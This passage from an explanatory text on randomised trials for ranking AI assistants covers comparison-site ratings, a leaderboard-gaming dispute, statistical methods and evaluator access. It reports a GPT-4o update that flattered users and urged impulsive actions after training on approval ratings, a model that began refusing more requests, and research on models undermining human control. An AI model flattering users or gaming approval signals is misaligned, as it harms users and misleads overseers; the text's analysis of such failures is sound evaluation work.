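A court deciding whether to introduce a risk score for every case needs the effect from a trial that randomises professionals. The effect from randomising cases is useful to a court that plans to use the score only occasionally. The two effects are equal if the share of cases with advice makes no difference, as most trials of this kind assume.

Researchers often randomise cases anyway because it gives much more precise results. Each judge's cases with advice can be compared with the same judge's cases without it, so differences between strict and lenient judges cancel out. When researchers randomise judges, those differences remain. If each judge decides $m$ cases, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases with the same judge, the variance is larger than for independent cases by a factor of

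$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With 20 judges, 500 cases each and a correlation of only 0.02, this factor is about 11. The 10,000 cases provide about as much information as 900 independent ones. Adding cases for the same judges would hardly help, so the researchers would need to recruit more judges.

A two-level design can estimate both effects. Researchers first randomly assign each professional a share of cases with advice, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, and then randomly choose which cases get it. Economists use such designs to study help for job-seekers, because helping some people find work may take jobs from others. The Chinese hospital experiment used shares of 0% and 50%, so it could estimate the spillover, $E[Y(0, 0.5) - Y(0, 0)]$, but not what would happen if every patient had access. That would have required a third group of doctors whose patients were all offered the chatbot.

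The same choice arises when researchers rank two decision aids, A and B. If each judge sees advice from A in some cases and from B in others, A's mistakes may make the judge distrust both, and B may look no better than A even if its advice is better. Giving each judge only one aid avoids this, but the researchers then need enough judges to distinguish differences between the aids from differences between the judges.

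## Random assignment inside deployed AI services

AI services routinely randomise what users see, without recruiting anyone for a trial. Developers test new versions on a share of their users. Comparison websites show visitors replies from randomly chosen models. Language models also generate text partly by chance, so two people who send the same message can get different replies. This randomness could help to rank assistants, but the services mostly record whether people liked a reply and seldom record what happened to them afterwards.

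### Votes on comparison sites

The best-known comparison site is Chatbot Arena, which researchers at Berkeley launched in 2023 and later renamed LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Because the site picks the models at random, no model gets a better rating just because its fans ask easier questions. The votes measure how often visitors prefer one model's reply to another's on the kinds of prompts they type.

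The site converts votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength $\beta$ and assumes that

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B)}}.$$

Suppose 1,000 visitors compare A and B, and 640 prefer A. The formula fits these votes when $\beta_A - \beta_B = \ln(640/360) \approx 0.575$. Multiplying this difference by 400/ln 10, or about 174, converts it to the chess rating scale. A is rated 100 points above B, with a margin of error of about 22 points.

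With more models, the ratings also predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If visitors prefer B to a third model, C, 64% of the time, C is 200 points behind A, and the formula predicts that they will prefer A to C 76% of the time. This prediction can be wrong if A writes better poems and C writes better code, because the result then depends on what visitors ask for.

*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the ratings vary with the prompt. It trains a language model to read a prompt $z$ and produce a strength $\beta_k(z)$ for every AI model $k$. This strength resembles a conditional effect, but it depends on the question and not on the person asking it. The method can also send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. Frick and colleagues entered such a system in Chatbot Arena, where it reached first place in January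 2025. This was a fair test of the matching, because the votes came from new visitors and not from the data used to design it. But the method learns which model people will prefer, which may not be the safest one for them.

### The dispute over the ratings

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the site's rules favoured a few large companies by letting them test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Singh and colleagues identified 27 private versions that Meta tested before releasing Llama 4.

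This is the winner's curse again. Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions, and each gets 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents. Each rating then has a standard error of about 11 points, and the best-rated version will on average appear about 22 points better than it is. New votes on that version would remove this overestimate, as long as the site doesn't combine them with the old ones. If the versions differ in quality, private testing also helps the company find a better one, and that improvement would remain after the new votes.

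The critique also found that the site gave large companies more data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Companies can use this data to train models that the site's visitors will like. In one experiment, training on the site's data raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on a separate test built from the site's prompts.

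LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and disputed its figures on open models. It said that any company could submit models for private testing, and that submitting more models than other companies wasn't unfair to them. It also defended withholding the scores of unreleased models by saying that the public can't use them or check the results.

Equal access to testing would make the competition fairer, but it wouldn't remove the statistical error from publishing only the best of many results. The product on the leaderboard must also be the one people can use. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation, and the different version it released to the public ranked far lower.

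### Why a preferred reply isn't a measure of benefit

Even a fair comparison site would rank replies by preference. Imagine 100 people who want to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel better. Assistant A congratulates them, and assistant B urges them to ask their doctor first. If 70 of them prefer A's reply, A gets a rating 147 points higher than B's. But suppose 20 of the 100 would stop taking the medicine after reading only A's reply, compared with 5 after reading only B's. If stopping is dangerous for them, B is safer.

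A site that shows two replies side by side randomises which models people compare, but it doesn't assign anybody to use one of them. Each voter has read both replies, so even if the site followed voters for longer, it couldn't attribute a bad outcome to either one.

Votes can still be a reasonable guide when users can tell whether a reply helped, for instance because their program now runs. They are a poor guide when the harm appears later or when users like the reply that harms them, as with the sycophantic replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

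### The sycophancy episode at OpenAI

In an A/B test, developers randomly give some users a new version and leave the others with the old one, which avoids the problem of people reading both replies. The test can estimate the new version's effect on anything the company records, and it can be large enough to study rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a test on just under 0.1% of them would be enough to detect a doubling of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users.

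In spring 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, partly because of favorable A/B test results, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including one that trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

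Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts try the model and gave it to a small number of users. The user test recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between replies and patterns of use. The automated test results were generally good, and users seemed to like the new version. Some of the experts thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the experts' unease against the users' approval and released the update.

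OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see that the model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. The company changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the randomisation failed. The test measured whether users liked the update, and apparently they did. A larger test would have measured their approval more precisely and made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. The test was also unlikely to expose flattery. OpenAI had used thumbs-up ratings both to train the model and to judge it, so a model that learned to win approval by flattery would also do well on the test.

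The account includes no figures from the test and no measure of harm to users, so the conclusion that the update was worse depends on OpenAI's own judgement of the model's behaviour. The experiments on sycophancy make that judgement plausible, but we can't tell from the episode how many people were worse off.

OpenAI has since said it will block a release over problems such as deception or personality even when the A/B test results are good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to improve its user experiments. One way to improve them would be to keep the random assignment and ask a sample of users about their lives a few weeks later. With 5,000 answers from each group, the difference in a well-being score would have a margin of error of about 0.04 standard deviations. However, the comparison would be biased if the new version changed which users answered.

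### Learning from replies that users didn't see

An A/B test compares whole versions of an assistant, so it can't show which part of an update caused harm. Using chat logs to compare users who got warmer or more factual replies with those who didn't can mislead, because an assistant adapts its replies to the user. For example, lonely people may get warmer replies because they write about loneliness. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose a method that avoids this problem by using the randomness in the model's own output.

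The service records the reply a user saw and at least one reply they could have seen instead. It also records how likely the unseen reply was relative to the one shown, and some outcome for the user. The analyst labels both replies for a feature such as warmth. Let $V_i$ be 1 if user $i$ saw a warm reply and 0 if they saw a plain one, and let $V_i^N$ be the same label for the reply they didn't see.

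The analyst keeps only the pairs with one warm reply and one plain one. If both replies in a pair were equally likely to be shown, the effect is

$$\tau = E[Y_i \mid V_i = 1, V_i^N = 0] - E[Y_i \mid V_i = 0, V_i^N = 1].$$

Suppose a service has 1,000 lonely users and 1,000 others. It drafts two replies for each person and tosses a coin to decide which one to send. Drafts are warm 80% of the time for lonely users and 20% for the others. Suppose also that 30% of the lonely users and 10% of the others will be distressed a week later, whatever reply they get.

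An ordinary comparison makes warm replies look harmful. Warm replies go to 800 lonely users and 200 others. Of these users, 26% become distressed, compared with 14% of those who get plain replies. The analyst can instead compare only users whose two drafts differed in warmth. There are 320 lonely users and 320 others, and the coin flip assigns warm replies to about half of each group. The distress rate is 20% with either kind of reply, so the analyst correctly estimates an effect of zero without needing to know who is lonely.

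The analysis has to leave out people whose two drafts were both warm or both plain, because the coin toss did not affect the warmth of what they read. Comparing the people who had two warm drafts with those who had two plain ones would again compare mostly lonely users with mostly other users.

Sometimes a system is more likely to show one item than the other. If $P_i$ is the probability that it would choose the item that person $i$ actually saw from the pair, the formula becomes

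$$\tau = E\left[\frac{S_i Y_i}{P_i} \,\middle|\, V_i \neq V_i^N\right],$$

where $S_i$ is 1 for people who saw the warm item and −1 for those who saw the plain one. If the system picks the warm item 80% of the time, each person who saw it gets a weight of 1.25, and each person who saw the plain one gets a weight of 5.

Some developers could collect this data already. Many services that host language models, including some from OpenAI and Google, can return the probability of a reply. A developer would request two replies instead of one, which doubles the cost of the sampled requests. If probabilities aren't available, the developer can later rerun the same model with the same prompt and context to see how often it produces a warm reply. Athey and colleagues suggest repeating this until the kind of reply the user saw has come up a set number of times. If it takes 20 attempts to get five warm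 replies, the estimated weight is 20/5 = 4.

The repeated replies have to come from the same model version as the originals, with the same system prompt and settings. The analyst can check this by looking at, say, all the cases where 30% of the repeated replies were warm. About 30% of the original replies in those cases should have been warm too. The method also can't estimate the effect of warm replies on users who would almost always or almost never get one, because their replies vary too little by chance.

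### What the estimate includes

Warm replies may also be longer, more flattering or less factual. The method estimates the effect of warm replies as the system writes them, including the effects of other traits that tend to come with warmth. A developer who is thinking of instructing the model to be warmer may want this estimate, provided the instruction produces the same sort of warm replies. The estimate doesn't show the effect of changing warmth alone.

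The analyst could separate the effects of warmth and flattery by comparing only pairs of responses that differ in warmth but are equally flattering. If the model flatters users whenever it is warm, the log contains no such pairs and the analyst can't use it to separate the two effects. An effect estimated in one assistant may also not hold in another that combines warmth with more accurate advice.

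The pairs that differ in warmth behave like an ordinary experiment, so an analyst could fit a causal forest to them. But the forest might find differences between users that come only from the replies the system drafts for them. Suppose extra warmth matters less when a reply is already fairly warm, and lonely users get warmer drafts. Lonely users will then seem to respond less to warmth, even if they would react to the same pair of drafts as other users do. Athey and colleagues recommend comparing users whose pairs have the same average level of the feature (here, warmth).

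The paper develops the method mathematically and demonstrates it with a constructed example about appeals for loans. Nobody yet knows how well the method would work with the logs of a large chatbot.

### Rating one reply at a time

Athey and colleagues also propose a way to compare two language models. A user sends a prompt, and both models write a reply. The service shows the user one of the two replies at random and asks for a rating. The difference between the models' average ratings estimates how much more users like one model's replies than the other's.

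This is easier for users than reading two long replies, and it could work for whole conversations. Because each person sees only one model's reply, researchers can attribute any immediate change in what the person believes or does to that model. The ratings are noisier, though, because some people give higher ratings than others. Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,570 ratings of each model.

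The proposal doesn't by itself measure lasting harm. A rating, like the thumbs-up in OpenAI's test, records the user's immediate opinion of a reply. If the service also chooses a model separately for each prompt, a regular user will soon have had replies from both models, so an outcome a month later can't be attributed to either.

Harm that builds up slowly is also almost impossible to detect from single replies. Suppose 10% of users become dependent on an assistant, and 500 warm replies raise the risk by 5 percentage points. If the effects add up evenly, one warm reply raises the risk by 0.01 percentage points. Detecting that change from one reply per person would take about 140 million people for each kind of reply. A trial that assigned each person to a warm or a plain assistant for all 500 replies would need about 570 people in each group. To rank assistants by dependence, researchers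 therefore have to randomise people, keep them with the same assistant for months and measure dependence directly.

### Who could run a trial between companies

OpenAI can randomly assign its users to different versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic can do the same with Claude, but neither can send a random half of its users to the other company. Combining their experiments wouldn't allow a comparison of ChatGPT with Claude either, because the experiments have no version in common, just as nurses in different Copenhagen districts had no shared colleagues.

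Outsiders now have more access to AI companies, but for other purposes. In October 2026, Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its findings without a veto from the company. Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The consulting firm Accenture will also test Anthropic's models and their safeguards (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026).

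OpenAI followed in November with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviours such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). According to OpenAI's plans, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training.

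None of these projects, as the organisations describe them, measures what happens to users. METR seems the best placed to compare the two companies because it works with both, but its access covers models, training and monitoring. It would need permission to see the companies' user experiments, and could then compare ChatGPT with Claude only if somebody had randomly assigned people to one or the other.

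Limits on publication would also matter for a ranking. METR could state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which METR was allowed to disclose had happened. According to the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research has a similar right at OpenAI, which may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Readers would find it hard to judge a ranking of assistants if a company had removed the harm rates and standard errors.

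Some researchers find OpenAI's arrangements too narrow. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

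Evaluators with access to one company's user experiments could still make rankings more useful by checking that the assignment was random, that the company chose its outcomes in advance and that it didn't hide unfavourable results. Outsiders can rarely do this today. Athey and colleagues note that large technology firms run thousands of experiments a year, but academic researchers seldom get the data.

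Researchers can compare different companies' assistants without access to the companies' internal systems. An employer or health service that offers several companies' models could assign its users among them at random, although this would test the models in its own interface. Researchers could also recruit people, randomly assign them subscriptions to the ordinary products and follow them for six months. At $20 a month, a trial of four assistants with 3,100 people each would cost about $1.5 million in subscriptions. It could detect a difference of one percentage point between two assistants in a harm that affects 2% of users. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000, subscriptions would cost about $56 million to compare only two assistants, so researchers would probably need the companies' cooperation or a law that required it.

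## Where the assumptions fail for AI

Suppose researchers bought people subscriptions to rival assistants and followed them for six months. During that time, the developers would update their models, some participants would switch to an assistant they liked better, and others would pass on their assistant's advice to friends. By the time the results appeared, companies might have withdrawn every version in the trial.

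For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of how AI changes people's performance. They sorted the difficulties into nine kinds and judged how specific each is to language models. Only one, a treatment that changes during the trial, had little precedent in other fields. Four others were familiar, but the usual remedies for them work poorly with AI. These were choosing a control group, differences in people's skill with AI, participants who influence one another or break the rules, and participants' expectations. For the remaining four, such as recruiting the right people and applying results to later models, the usual remedies still mostly work. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, and nearly all the interviewees' studies compared people with AI to people without it, which is in some ways harder than comparing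 two assistants.

Human providers change too. Therapists in clinical trials follow manuals and have supervisors, but *Trials of Intervention Principles* (Mohr, Schueller and colleagues, 2015) questions whether this makes therapy as constant as a drug, and notes that clinics rarely deliver it as the trial did. The Copenhagen nurses probably learned on the job, and the families they visited could talk to each other. A ranking of AI assistants therefore has a special problem only where assistants change more than the providers in those studies did, or where users have more contact with each other than the participants did.

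### Variation that does no harm

A chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, but its effect on a person is still well defined. Let $R$ stand for the replies that assistant $k$ happens to generate, and $Y_i(k, R)$ for what happens to person $i$ after reading them. The potential outcome is then an average over all the replies the assistant might have given:

$$\bar Y_i(k) = E_R\big[Y_i(k, R)\big].$$

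As long as the assistant generates replies the same way throughout the trial, an ordinary comparison of groups estimates the average of this quantity, and the usual standard errors already include the extra noise from varying replies. A nurse's advice also varies in wording each time she gives it. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* (2026) makes the related point that, in repeated studies, a treatment can count as the same if it produces the same distribution of outcomes.

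Some services use a router, which sends easy requests to a small model and hard ones to a larger model. If the routing rule stays fixed, the router is part of the assistant, and random assignment gives a fair estimate of the whole assistant's effect. It doesn't give a fair comparison of the models behind the router. For example, if the service sends distressed users to the larger model, that model's users may do worse even if it is the better model. If the company changes the rule, for instance to use the small model more at busy times, the assistant becomes a different treatment.

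An assistant's memory of earlier conversations matters more. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) reports an experiment without such memory, in which researchers sent a language model 320 separate requests, each in one of two fixed formats. No request could affect another, and each format was identical every time, so it was reasonable to assume no interference and well-defined arms, although the data couldn't test either assumption. With a companion app, Monday's conversation changes Tuesday's, so each person has to stay with one assistant for the whole trial. The assistant's effect then includes how it adapts to that person, just as a nurse's effect includes how the nurse adapts to a patient.

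Prior use is harder to deal with. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years and is assigned to Claude starts with an assistant that has no information about them. *Not Just Why, but When and for Whom* cites a proposal to treat different starting times as different versions of a treatment. If most participants are long-time ChatGPT users, the trial compares ChatGPT after years of use with Claude at first use. ChatGPT may then look better on advice quality and worse on dependence, which has had years to develop. Researchers can give everyone a new account, but they will then learn only about new users.

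### Updates during a trial

Paskov and colleagues interviewed someone who was designing a cybersecurity study when the model began to refuse more requests, although its name stayed the same. The study's researchers could no longer get the earlier version.

If a developer updates an assistant during a trial, random assignment still gives a valid comparison, but the result may be useless. Suppose each participant uses an assistant for one month, and the developer of A releases an update after half the participants have finished and before the rest start. A harms 4% of users before the update and 2% after it, while B harms 3% throughout. The trial finds a harm rate of 3% for both, which is correct for the trial period as a whole, but A was worse than B before the update and is now better.

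If the trial enrols people in both arms every week, the analyst can compare A with B separately before and after the update. Comparing A's earlier users with its later ones would be less reliable, because the season or the kind of recruits may have changed. The same changes would affect B's users, so if B stayed the same, the shift in the gap from +1 to −1 point measures the effect of the update. To have an 80% chance of detecting each gap, the trial would need about 5,300 people per assistant before the update and 3,800 after it. Staggered enrolment works for harms that appear within weeks, but to study dependence over six months, researchers would have to follow people through several versions.

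A developer may also release an update to some users before others. Suppose A's new version reaches people with newer phones first. A causal forest might then show A as safer for richer users, even though the difference came from the version. If nobody recorded who had which version, the analyst can still bound a version's harm rate. Suppose 30% of A's users had the new version, and the two versions' harm rates differ by at most 2 percentage points. The old version's harm rate is then within 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 percentage points of A's overall rate. *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption* (2025) develops a more general method, which gives a range for the effect instead of a single figure.

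The most direct remedy is to run the whole trial on one fixed version of the model, which is called pinning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends this, and the people Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted providers to guarantee it for the length of a study. A pinned model varies less than a nurse does. But researchers also have to fix the system prompt, safety filters and memory, so the assistant they test differs from the one in the ordinary app.

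Pinning also can't keep a ranking current. *Methodological Challenges in Randomized Controlled Trials on Smartphone-Based Treatment in Psychiatry* cites an Australian study in which publicly funded trials took a median of 7.1 years from funding to their main publication. Few AI models stay on the market that long. Mohr and colleagues add that locking a version preserves any defects the trial uncovers. If a defect endangers users, the researchers can't ethically leave it in place.

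### Ranking an update policy

Medical researchers faced this problem earlier. In *Trials and fast changing technologies*, Lilford, Braunholtz and colleagues (2000) describe how the designs of tubes for repairing a weakened aorta changed almost monthly. They argue against waiting for the designs to settle, because by then doctors may have made up their minds without good evidence. They propose "tracker" trials that start early and follow the technology as it develops. According to *Evidence-based medicine in rapidly changing technologies* (2008), such trials have flexible protocols, no fixed sample size and repeated interim analyses. The analyst has to correct for the repeated testing, because testing the data five times at the usual 5% level raises the false positive rate to about 14%.

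Mohr and colleagues propose a related approach for health apps. Before the trial, the researchers write down the principle they want to test, such as "setting goals and tracking meals helps people lose weight". They may then improve the app as long as the principle stays the same. Adding barcode scanning to the food diary MyFitnessPal would be acceptable because it only makes tracking easier. Adding a social network would not, because pressure from friends is another way to lose weight. The researchers report every change, and the result applies to the principle rather than to one version of the app.

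With AI assistants, researchers can define an arm as "whatever version the developer currently offers". They then rank the developers' update policies. If a share $w_v$ of the use during the trial is of version $v$, and the effect of each version doesn't depend on the others, the trial estimates

$$\tau = \sum_v w_v\,\tau_v.$$

Letting the assistants update during the trial suits a school that buys a year's subscription, because the school will get the updates. The results also reflect how a developer handles mistakes. OpenAI began to withdraw its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, so the update would have received little weight. A trial that pinned that version would have measured months of sycophancy that ordinary users never experienced.

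The estimate predicts future versions only if they resemble past ones, and a trial covers few versions. Suppose a developer releases five during the trial, and their harm rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Even with enough users to measure each rate perfectly, a 95% prediction for the sixth version's rate would have a margin of about plus or minus 1.5 points.

### People who switch assistants

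Suppose assistant A harms 10% of its users, B harms 8% and C harms 2%. Researchers randomly assign people to the three assistants. Everyone assigned to B or C uses that assistant, but half of those assigned to A switch to C. The harm rate among people assigned to A is then 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%, so A looks safer than B even though A is the most dangerous.

The 6% is a correct intention-to-treat effect, and it may be what a school needs to know if its pupils can open C on their phones. A regulator deciding whether A is fit for sale needs the 10%, because the 6% depends on pupils being able to switch to C. If C closed or started to charge, more pupils would stay with A, and its measured harm rate would rise towards 10%.

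Counting only the people who stayed with A fixes the problem if the switchers are typical users. But suppose A would harm 16% of the switchers and 4% of the others, perhaps because vulnerable people soon notice that A is bad for them. A's average is still 10%, and B and C still harm 8% and 2% of each group.

| Estimate for A | Switchers are typical | Switchers are vulnerable | Same estimate for B |
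|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if everyone used it | 10% | 10% | 8% |
| Harm among everyone assigned to it | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Harm among those who stayed with it | 10% | 4% | 8% |
| Instrumental variables, compared with C | +8 points | +2 points | +6 points |

The last row uses assignment as an instrument, as in the hospital trial where the researchers divided the effect of offering a chatbot by the share of patients who used it. If switchers are typical, the A arm has 4 points more harm than the C arm, and half its members used A, so the estimate is 4/0.5 = 8 points. If switchers are vulnerable, the difference between the arms is 1 point, so the estimate is 1/0.5 = 2 points. Both estimates are correct for the people who stayed with A. But the estimate of 6 points for B covers everybody, so comparing it with the 2 points for A compares two different groups and ranks A as safer.

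The analyst can avoid assumptions about the switchers by reporting a range. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Identifying Power of Generalized Monotonicity for Average Treatment Effects*, work out how wide the range must be. When switchers are typical, 5% of the people in the A arm used A and came to harm. Half the arm used C instead, so their outcomes with A are unknown. If A had harmed none of them, its overall harm rate would be 5%, and if it had harmed all of them, 55%. B's rate is exactly 8%, so A could be anywhere from 3 points safer than B to 47 points more dangerous. The width of this range, 50 points, is the share of people who left A plus the share who left B. Bai and colleagues prove that the range stays as wide even if the analyst assumes that people who refuse A when assigned to it would never use it otherwise. To narrow it, the analyst has to assume something about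 the outcomes.

In this example, B is safer unless the switchers are much less prone to harm than the users who stayed. A harmed 10% of those who stayed, and it is more dangerous than B if it would have harmed more than 6% of the switchers, because 5 + 0.5 × 6 = 8%. Ranking B as safer therefore takes only a mild assumption about the switchers, and readers can judge how likely it is to hold.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting the intention-to-treat effect as the main result, with an estimate for compliers as a check. It also recommends tracking actual use with activity logs and defining compliance in advance, for example as using the assigned tool for more than 80% of tasks. Without these logs, nobody could calculate the range above or know that half the A arm had left.

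### Why several arms make instruments harder to use

The table is a simple case because everyone who left A went to C, which was also the comparison arm. Suppose the comparison is instead a group without AI, in which 4% are harmed. Harm is 2 points higher in the A arm, where half the members used A. Dividing 2 by 0.5 gives an effect of 4 points, but the true effect of A is 6 points. The division is wrong because it assumes the switchers fared the same as the comparison group, when they did better because they used C.

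The usual remedy is to solve for all the effects together. With $\tau_A$ and $\tau_C$ for the effects compared with no AI, the two arms give

$$0.5\,\tau_A + 0.5\,\tau_C = 2, \qquad \tau_C = -2,$$

so $\tau_A = 6$, as it should be. But this assumes that C has the same effect on the switchers as on everyone else. If C lowered harm by 5 points among the switchers and raised it by 1 among the others, its average effect would still be −2. The A arm would then have only 0.5 points more harm than the group without AI, and the equations would give $\tau_A = 3$.

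*Instrumental variables with unordered treatments* (Heinesen, Hvid and colleagues, 2022) sets out three requirements for when effects vary between people. Researchers need a separate instrument for each option, which random assignment to several arms provides. They must also know what each person would have used without the assignment. Finally, if being assigned to A doesn't make someone use A, it mustn't make them use C either. The switchers in the example break this last requirement. People who already use a chatbot complicate the second, because A then replaces their old chatbot rather than no AI.

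Heinesen and colleagues studied students in Norway and Denmark who had narrowly gained or missed a place in their preferred field. The conditions failed to some extent in both countries. The resulting error is often small, but it becomes large when many people break the conditions and the effects on them differ greatly from the effects on other people. The applicants had ranked the fields they wanted, so the researchers knew each applicant's next choice. Researchers comparing AI assistants could get the same information by asking participants, before the random draw, which assistants they would choose first and second.

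In a trial with two treatments, researchers can check part of this. *Robustness of the Encouragement Design in a Two-Treatment Randomized Control Trial* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2013) shows that a causal reading is possible if people can enter only the programme they are assigned to. If some people enter a programme without being assigned to it, its uptake should be the same in the control group as among people assigned to the other programme. In the example, half the A arm used C and nobody in the control group did, so this check would reveal the problem. A company can use log-ins to restrict access to its own products, but not to other companies' products. Users who dislike their assigned assistant can therefore switch to another in seconds, which patients can't do with an assigned nurse.

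### Refusals, drop-out and control groups that use AI

Some people won't join a trial that might take away their AI. METR (2026) had this problem in an experiment where experienced software developers listed their tasks and were told at random, for each one, whether they could use AI. An earlier experiment, in early 2025, had found that AI made such tasks take 19% longer. When METR began the new one with 57 developers in August 2025, more people declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of developers also said they left some tasks off their lists for the same reason. One left off tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

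In the new data, AI shortened tasks by 18% among the returning developers and 4% among the new ones, but both confidence intervals extended to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because the people and tasks that gain most were missing from the data. A trial of companion apps would probably lose the people most attached to their app, who may be the most likely to become dependent. The trial would then understate dependence among users in general, though it could still rank the apps for those who took part. Fewer people should refuse to take part if every arm gets an assistant.

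METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers can't withhold. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but expects this would deter more developers and detect effects less reliably.

People in a control group may use AI anyway. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expects much more cheating than in drug trials, where people can rarely get the drug elsewhere. This can make A's effect look smaller or larger, depending on which AI they use. If 30% of the control group secretly used A, the group's harm rate would rise from 4% to 5.8%, and A would seem to add 4.2 percentage points of harm instead of 6. If they used C, the group's rate would fall to 3.4%, and A would seem to add 6.6 points. Neither error affects a comparison of A with B, which doesn't involve the control group.

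Interviewees suggested lending participants restricted laptops and letting them admit to cheating at the end without penalty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an eight-week trial that compared AI with ordinary internet access over 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. Researchers can watch what people use in a laboratory, but they can't do so when studying lonely people at home.

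Drop-out can hide the harm a trial is meant to measure. Suppose 1,000 people use A, 100 of them come to harm, and half of those 100 stop answering surveys. The harm rate among the remaining 950 is 5.3%, so A again looks safer than B, whose rate is 8%. If nobody knows what happened to the 50 missing people, A's true rate could be anywhere from 5% to 10%, and the two can't be ranked. Drop-out can also make an assistant look more harmful than it is, for example if people leave a therapy app because they have recovered.

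*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends monitoring drop-out in each arm as a possible sign of harm and setting thresholds in advance for pausing the trial. Hospital or insurance records would be better because they include people who ignore surveys, as the Danish registers did for the nurses' children. But few official records would show that someone had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot.

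### Users who affect one another

Many online services train their algorithms on user data, so data from one arm of an experiment can change the treatment in the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes a test of a new recommendation algorithm that favours recent content. Users who get the new algorithm click on more recent content, and the service trains both algorithms on those clicks, so the old algorithm changes too. Researchers call the resulting error symbiosis bias. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) found evidence of it in a field experiment on a recommender system with millions of users.

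The same could happen if a company tested a warm and a plain version of an assistant and retrained both on thumbs-up ratings from all users. The plain version would learn from the warm version's users, so the two would become more alike and the test would probably understate the difference between them. Companies don't usually train on their rivals' user data, so a comparison of ChatGPT with Claude should largely avoid this problem.

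A developer can prevent this interference by not retraining during the test, or by training each version only on its own users. With separate training, each version learns from less data than it would after release. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) proposes keeping the shared data but giving more weight to the examples most likely to have come from the version's own arm. A developer could also switch all users back and forth between the versions so that only one is active at a time. However, *Reducing Symbiosis Bias* warns that effects carry over from one period to the next, as when someone who became dependent on the warm version in March is still dependent after the switch in April.

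Social contact is a problem with human providers too, for example when one mother tells another what the nurse said. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees worried most about it in classrooms, laboratories and workplaces. Suppose that giving every pupil in a school B instead of A would raise harm by 1 point, of which 0.7 comes from pupils' own use and 0.3 from their friends' use. If a trial assigns pupils individually, those with A and those with B have the same mix of friends, so the trial measures only the 0.7 points from pupils' own use.

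Researchers can find the full effect by randomly assigning whole classes or schools, which is called cluster randomisation. This multiplies the number of pupils needed by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, the same factor that applied to judges, where $m is the size of each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between two of its members. The table shows how many pupils a trial needs to detect a difference between harm rates of 1.5% and 2.5% if $\rho$ is 0.02.

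| Unit of assignment | Pupils per assistant | Units per assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Single pupils | 3,100 | 3,100 |
| Classes of 25 | 4,600 | 184 |
| Schools of 500 | 34,000 | 68 |

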